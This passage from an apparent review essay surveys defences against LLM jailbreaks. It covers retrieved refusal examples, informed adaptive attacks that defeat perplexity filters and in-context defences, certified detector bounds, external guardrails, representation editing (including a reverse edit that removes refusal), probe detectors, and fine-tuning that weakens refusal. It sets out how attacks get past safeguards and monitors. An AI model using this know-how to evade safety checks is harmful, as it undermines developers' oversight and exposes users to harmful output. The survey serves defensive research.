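| ReNeLLM (requests nested in other tasks) | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Retrieved examples defended better than fixed refusals against every attack. Skeleton Key still worked a fifth of the time, and a third of the time on Qwen, even after the developer had supplied 100 examples of it. The lookup was accurate, so in the remaining failures the models probably complied despite having a refusal of the same trick in the prompt. Part of the improvement may come from the instruction to answer safely and ethically that surrounds the retrieved examples.

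Taiye Chen and colleagues call the overhead negligible in one passage and manageable in another, and "manageable" is fairer. In their test on MMLU questions, adding four examples raised the running time by two-thirds, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The lookup accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and the longer inputs accounted for the rest. The retrieval model also needed 29 GB of memory, which nearly doubled total memory use. A provider could share that model among many chatbots, which would reduce the relative overhead, but the overhead is substantial for someone running one 7-billion-parameter model.

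Average scores on programming, maths and general knowledge hardly fell. But those tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the questions most likely to have a close match in the pool of 50,000 refusals and so be refused unnecessarily.

No attacker in these experiments knew the pool or tried to mislead the lookup. Taiye Chen and colleagues acknowledge that very new attacks may get through. They consider it impossible to protect against every jailbreak, so they propose repairing the defence quickly after each new one is discovered. That is a sensible aim, but it leaves the model exposed to a new attack until the developer notices it.

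### A stronger informed attacker

Huanran Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave two of Wei's own defences a much harder test. They used 50 AdvBench requests and an attack that adds 20 tokens. The attacker prepared these tokens against the undefended model in one condition and against the complete system, including the defence, in the other.

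| Defence | Vicuna-7B, uninformed | Vicuna-7B, informed | Llama-3-8B, uninformed | Llama-3-8B, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| In-context defense | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning | 14% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Random token replacement | 8% | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| Random masking | 14% | 14% | 0% | 20% |

The first three defences gave no measurable protection against the informed attacker. (A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability.) The scoring method searched for refusal phrases, which can overcount successes. But the same method produced the low success rates for uninformed attackers, so overcounting can't explain a jump from 0% to 100%.

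Mo and colleagues had also tested informed attackers, and GCG succeeded only 23% of the time against their prefix on Vicuna. Scoring may explain some of the difference, but the strength of the attack probably matters more. Huanran Chen and colleagues measured the effect of attack strength on Llama-3-8B behind the perplexity filter. An attack on both the model and the filter succeeded 88.0% of the time, and 99.3% with up to five times as many steps. An attack that ignored the filter succeeded only 8.0% of the time with the lower step limit. An adaptive attack can fail because the evaluators ran it for too few steps or didn't account for part of the defence, so a low success rate from one such attack is weak evidence of safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends the argument to prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and concludes that stronger adaptive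 attacks bypass existing defences there too.

The two random defences seem to be exceptions. They replace or blank out a quarter of the tokens at random and have a second model reconstruct the text before the chatbot reads it. Huanran Chen and colleagues warn against trusting the low attack success rates, because randomness makes it hard to tell which changes help an attack. The search may therefore miss attacks that would work. Random replacement also made Vicuna more vulnerable to the in-context attack, whose success rate rose from 34% to 84%. Perhaps the damaged input led to confused responses without refusal phrases, which the scoring would count as successes.

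### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe, so Huanran Chen and colleagues also derived guarantees that hold for every attack within a limit. The guarantees apply to a detector of harmful requests, not to a chatbot's answers. The detector scores many noisy copies of a request for harmfulness, from 0 to 1, and the system flags the request if the average score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

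The argument is easiest to follow for random masking, which hides each token with probability $\beta$. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, a noisy copy shows no trace of the change when the mask covers all $d$ of them, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. In the worst case, the detector gives every other copy a score of 0. Those other copies can have contributed at most $1-\beta^d$ to the original average, so

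$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a harmful request with an average score of 0.995 will still average at least 0.095 after one changed token and at least 0.005 after two. After three, the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee. The system is therefore guaranteed to flag the request after two changes if the threshold is below 0.005.

The experiments used a threshold of 0.000046, which the average score could reach if a single copy in about 22,000 scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Huanran Chen and colleagues chose it using harmless MT-Bench prompts, but did not separately estimate how often it would flag harmless requests in general. At a more ordinary threshold of 0.1, the guarantee fell to an average of zero changed tokens, as the formula suggests, since even a perfect score of 1 drops to a bound of exactly 0.1 after one change. Each certificate also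 took a million noisy copies.

With random replacement in place of masking, a GPT-4o detector could guarantee its verdict against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. This is close to the useful maximum for these short requests. The researchers marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make each request harmless, and found that an attacker could change 2.12 tokens on average before the request became harmless. For attacks that add text at the end, a Llama-3-8B detector with more noise could guarantee its verdict against an average of 6.41 changed tokens. That figure counts substitutions within a padded region, so the detector may not withstand every added text of six tokens. It is also well below the 20 tokens that the attack in the previous test used.

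The guarantees are mathematically proven, but only for attacks that replace a small number of tokens in a request. They don't cover insertions, deletions or rewrites of the whole request, and most of the jailbreaks in this literature fall outside them.

### Filters outside the model

Developers can also leave the prompt unchanged and put a separate filter around the model. The filter checks the request before it reaches the model, or the response before it reaches the user, and substitutes a refusal if it detects harm. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's Moderation and Meta's Prompt Guard among the filters that judge requests with a trained classifier. Meta released a second version of Prompt Guard in April 2025, and one of its models has 86 million parameters, about an eightieth as many as Vicuna-7B.

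A filter is appealing because an attack then has to get past both the filter and the model. If each failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail together only 1% of the time. But the failures aren't independent when an attacker designs one text to defeat both, and such an attack succeeded 99.3% of the time against Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter. A filter may also stop only some kinds of attack. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 92% to 0% but didn't change the success rates of AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, because those attacks use readable text.

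A filter on responses has one advantage over any defence that acts on the request, which is that a harmful answer must contain the harmful information to be useful, however well the attacker disguises the question. The exception is when the attacker gets the model to encode the answer too. The drawback is that the system must generate the answer before checking it, and either hold it back until the check is done or risk showing part of it.

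Attack success alone is a poor basis for choosing among these options. The survey of guardrails also measures added delay, extra memory and the share of harmless requests blocked. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, which compares 13 attacks and five defences, found that results across several such properties often contradict conclusions based only on attack success. False alarms matter especially because harmful requests are rare. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about 10,000 of them to stop at most 100 harmful ones.

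## Editing and reading a model's internal representations

Adversarial representation engineering, unlike a protective prefix, changes the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weights until the model's representations of chosen inputs show a desired pattern, such as the one that accompanies a refusal.

### Training a model against a classifier

To strengthen refusal, the developer collects two contrasting sets of inputs, harmful requests and ordinary ones. About a hundred of each are enough. The model reads every input, and the developer records its representation at the last token in the last five layers. Three steps then repeat:

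1. A small two-layer classifier learns to tell the two sets of representations apart.
2. With the classifier frozen, training adjusts the language model until the classifier assigns its representations to the desired set.
3. The adjusted model reads the inputs again, and the classifier trains on the new representations.

Let $D(r)$ be the probability, according to the classifier, that a representation $r$ has the desired property. $R_T$ holds the representations that should have it, $R_A$ holds the contrasting ones, and $G_\theta(x)$ is the model's representation of input $x$. The classifier and the language model then minimize, in turn,

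$$L_D = -\frac{1}{|R_T|+|R_A|}\Big[\sum_{r\in R_T}\ln D(r)+\sum_{r\in R_A}\ln\big(1-D(r)\big)\Big], \qquad L_G = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}\ln D\big(G_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $I$ contains the inputs from both sets. Training can stop when the classifier no longer does better than guessing. For two sets of equal size, its loss is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

The second step trains pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the model's own weight matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A 4,096-by-8 matrix multiplied by an 8-by-4,096 matrix gives a matrix of the same shape, but the two small matrices have only 65,536 entries to train.

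If the classifier were trained only once, the language model could easily learn to raise the classifier's score without refusing any more often. Five layers of a 7-billion-parameter model give about 20,000 numbers per input, so the classifier's first layer, with 512 units, has some 10 million weights to fit to fewer than a thousand examples. Many rules separate so few examples, including rules about length or punctuation, and the language model could learn to produce whatever superficial feature raises the score. Once both sets share that feature, it no longer separates them, so the retrained classifier has to rely on something else.

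Generative adversarial networks have the same two parts, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from photographs. The two train in alternation. The photographs stay fixed, whereas here both sets of representations come from the model that is changing. The language model also starts with abilities that the edit should preserve, while a generator usually starts with random weights.

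The classifier is the only adversary in this scheme. The method trains on plain requests without searching for jailbreaks, whereas adversarial training on images searches for attacks during training. Any protection against jailbreaks therefore has to carry over from the plain requests.

### How far the edit strengthened refusal

Some protection did carry over. These are refusal rates on AdvBench, with the in-context defense as a baseline:

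| Model and defence | No attack | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, none | 100.0% | 70.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, in-context defense | 100.0% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, edited | 100.0% | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 95.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, in-context defense | 99.7% | 4.0% | 18.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, edited | 100.0% | 44.3% | 32.3% |

Going by the paper's table, 55.7% of AutoDAN attacks and 67.7% of GCG attacks on the edited Vicuna still worked. The text mistakenly gives these success rates as 41.1% and 28.8%, which are the percentage-point gains in refusal rate.

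Under GCG, the edit raised the log-odds of refusal by about 2.6 on Vicuna, compared with 2.1 on Llama-2. Vicuna still ended up much less safe because it started with almost no resistance to the attack.

Two omissions make the results hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they reran GCG and AutoDAN against the edited models, which matters a great deal for the other defences. They also don't report how often the strengthened models refuse harmless requests. As written, $L_G$ pushes every input, including ordinary requests, towards the desired set, so the edited model could well refuse too much.

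The reverse edit nearly eliminated refusal in all three models they tested.

The same procedure can make a model more or less truthful. The contrasting inputs were ordinary instructions with and without a request for a truthful (or untruthful) answer. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Llama-2 chose the right answer 30.35% of the time before editing, 52.14% after an edit towards truthfulness, and 11.75% after an edit towards untruthfulness. The last score is well below the 22.60% expected from random guessing, so that model must still have had information about which answers were right.

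### A small model of safe and unsafe states

Representations can also be used to detect harmful requests without changing the model. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) borrowed a software engineering technique that replaces a system too large to analyse with a small model of its states.

They start with 64 harmful requests from AdvBench and 256 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, each with and without a response. They take the representations from the model's middle layer, reduce each to its 8 main directions of variation, and group the results into 32 clusters, or states. A state's safety score $u$ is the share of its training inputs that were safe. As the model reads a text token by token, it moves from state to state, and the method counts how often each move $T$ occurs in safe text. The score of an input with $l$ tokens is

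$$p(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}u(s_{l-k})+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}T(s_{l-k},s_{l-k+1}),$$

where $s_i$ is the state after token $i$ and $m$ is normally 3. One of their examples uses $m=5$. A request for hacking code passes through states that score 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the moves between them have probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The total is 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so the system refuses.

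On new requests from the same two sources, a randomly chosen safe request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmful one 97.5% of the time. For whole conversations the figure was 98.5%. Results on other data, averaged over six models, were more mixed:

| Test inputs | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Harmless inputs from other collections | 97% |
| Harmful inputs from other collections | 87% |
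| Harmful requests in a role-playing frame | 48% |
| Harmful requests in technical terms | 40% |
| Harmful requests with misspellings | 40% |
| WildJailbreak, a set of complex jailbreaks | 14% |

The method gives modest protection against jailbreaks, since about two-thirds of the jailbreak prompts got through, though Wei and colleagues describe it as useful. Its main advantage is speed. It adds about 0.01 seconds per request, compared with 2.86 seconds for asking the model itself whether the request is harmful.

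### What detectors learn

Wei is also joint first author of *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which casts doubt on this kind of detector. The paper studies probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's representations. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but did worse when trained on one harmful dataset and tested on others. The paper's text reports accuracy drops of 15 to 99 points, but its detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on harmless requests and 56 to 99 on harmful ones. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B detected 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

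Random guessing would have caught about half, so that probe had learned something misleading. It was trained with forbidden questions as the harmful class and Alpaca's instructions as the harmless class. AdvBench consists largely of instructions, so the probe may have learned little more than how to tell questions from instructions.

Two further experiments support this reading. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased them, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

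A weakness of the word-replacement test is that some of the altered requests were probably odd English, because GPT-4o was told to choose words that resemble the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rephrasing would have removed the oddness along with the pattern. The evidence from the alarming words doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

The objection still partly applies to ReGA. It caught 87% of harmful inputs from other collections, far more than these probes did. On HarmBench it caught 81%, against 56% for an ordinary neural classifier trained on the same representations, so reducing them to a few directions and states may well help. But ReGA was trained on AdvBench, whose requests resemble HarmBench's more than a list of questions does, so generalizing was easier for it. The drop to 40% on misspelled requests also suggests it depends on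 wording, since misspellings don't change the intent.

ReGA still needs to be tested on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Wei and colleagues give only one example, a question about singing "without drawing attention", a phrase that also appears in one of their jailbreak prompts. ReGA correctly let it through. A few hundred such pairs would show much more clearly than another set of ordinary chats whether ReGA can tell the two kinds of request apart.

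When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, likewise found that monitors that read the text were more accurate than probes. They set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses. On new data, their simplest probe caught 89.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3.9% of safe ones. A language model fine-tuned for the task caught 92.8% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. Probes still need much less computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

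### How harmless training weakens refusal

Further training may undo changes to the weights. Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own tasks, and this can weaken refusal even when the data contains nothing harmful. Guan and colleagues measured the effect on three models aligned with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to favour one response over another. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the success rate of one jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, which suggests that the models had become more likely to answer in general.

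Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), with Wei as one of three equal first authors, offer an explanation in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction that improves the task with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. The cosine similarity between the two directions exceeded 0.3 in many layers (0 would mean they were unrelated). Learning to follow instructions therefore also moved the model towards following harmful ones.

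Their remedy resembles sharpness-aware minimization, except that it perturbs the model's activations. (The "probe" of the title is this perturbation, not a classifier.) At each training step, the method computes a small harmful change to the weights, $\Delta W$, and checks what that change would do to the task loss:

$$L_{su}(W,V)=L_{\text{useful}}(W+\Delta W,\,V)-L_{\text{useful}}(W,\,V).$$

Suppose the task loss is 2.00 and the harmful change would lower it to 1.98. Then $L_{su}$ is −0.02, and ordinary training tends to move the model toward the harmful change. The method chooses a perturbation $V$ to raise $L_{su}$, adds it to the activations in layers 11 to 20, and then takes a normal training step with $V$ in place. The finished model doesn't need $V$.

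A moderation model flagged an average of 32.5% of three models' responses to harmful requests as unsafe before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% after fine-tuning with the new method. Task performance was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but each step took about 2.5 times as long. The best alternative was Lisa, an existing method that mixes safety data into the training, at 25.9%, less than three points higher than the new method.

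Llama-2's starting rate of 30.9% is surprisingly high, because half the test set came from AdvBench and Zhang and colleagues found that the model's chat version refused every AdvBench request. Wu and colleagues may have used a less aligned version or a stricter judge. Either way, the results may not hold for a model that starts out refusing nearly everything.

The method also helped when a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, with a harmful rate of 29.1% compared with 47.4% for ordinary training. An adaptive attack that used the method's own update against it raised the rate only to 27.6%, while models without the protection reached about 60%. Direct training on harmful data was more damaging, and after 100 steps the protected models' harmful rate was only about 5% lower on instruction-following tasks.

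A probe that detects harmful responses can recover some of the loss. When Guan and colleagues used one to block such responses from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, average jailbreak success fell from 50.0% to 4.2%.

### The first few tokens of a response

Refusal may be so easy to undo partly because alignment changes little beyond the start of a response. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2024 and called it shallow alignment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the pattern on Llama-3.1-8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). At each position in a response, they compared the aligned model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model, the version before alignment. The KL divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on.

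An attacker who can write the start of the response can exploit this, because alignment hardly changed how the model continues from there. Such attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time when the attacker supplied four tokens.

Bach and colleagues argue that training sends weaker signals to later positions. A simpler possibility is that alignment training has little left to teach at those positions, because even a base model will probably continue with a refusal once a response begins "I cannot".

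They also look for "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does, and treat them as signs of incomplete training. This interpretation is doubtful, because each model's probabilities sum to 1, so any difference between the models makes some tokens base-favored. These tokens were also most common at the start of responses, where alignment had changed the model most.

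Their remedy still works well. Penalizing these tokens as the model writes, which amplifies the difference between the aligned and base models at every position, cut the 47.5% to 0.2%. On Llama-2, a version built into training cut the success rate of a stronger form of the attack from 23.0% to 0.5%, and that of GCG from 51.0% to 0.4%. An earlier remedy from Qi and colleagues had already achieved most of this gain, reaching 0.8% and 1.6% in the same tests. Shallow alignment seems to result from how developers train models, and they can reduce it.

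### Recognizing harm without refusing

Another line of work separates recognizing harm from refusing. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a model represents the two as different directions. Each direction is the average representation of one group of texts minus that of another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly the same around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular in late layers, so an input can activate one without the other.

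Successful jailbreaks affected the model's harmfulness and refusal signals in different ways. Prompts that give the model a persona left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for persona prompts and PAIR's requests, and moderately for requests disguised as code. The model's activations therefore reflected the harm in its own output but did not stop it.

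The PAIR result complicates this account, since the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. The directions may also partly capture style, because Chua and colleagues computed the prompt directions by comparing AdvBench with ordinary chats, much the same kind of unmatched comparison that skewed the probe results. Their refusal direction for responses is better controlled, because they computed it by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same requests.

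Their defence fine-tunes the model so that both directions activate together on harmful text in requests and responses. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of this gain may come from the ordinary refusal training that the procedure also includes.

Alignment may also build on a tendency to refuse that models already have. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three base models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests before any alignment. In each model, an automated search found a subnetwork, containing under 1% of the parameters, that refused every harmful request by itself, while the rest of the model refused none.

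This is good evidence that small parts of a base model can support refusal, but weaker evidence that the search found *the* mechanism. The search selected neurons to produce refusals, and a subnetwork that refused everything would also score 100%. Separate searches of the same model found subnetworks that shared only 26% of their components. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that models implement refusal redundantly. If so, an edit to one subnetwork could leave others untouched.
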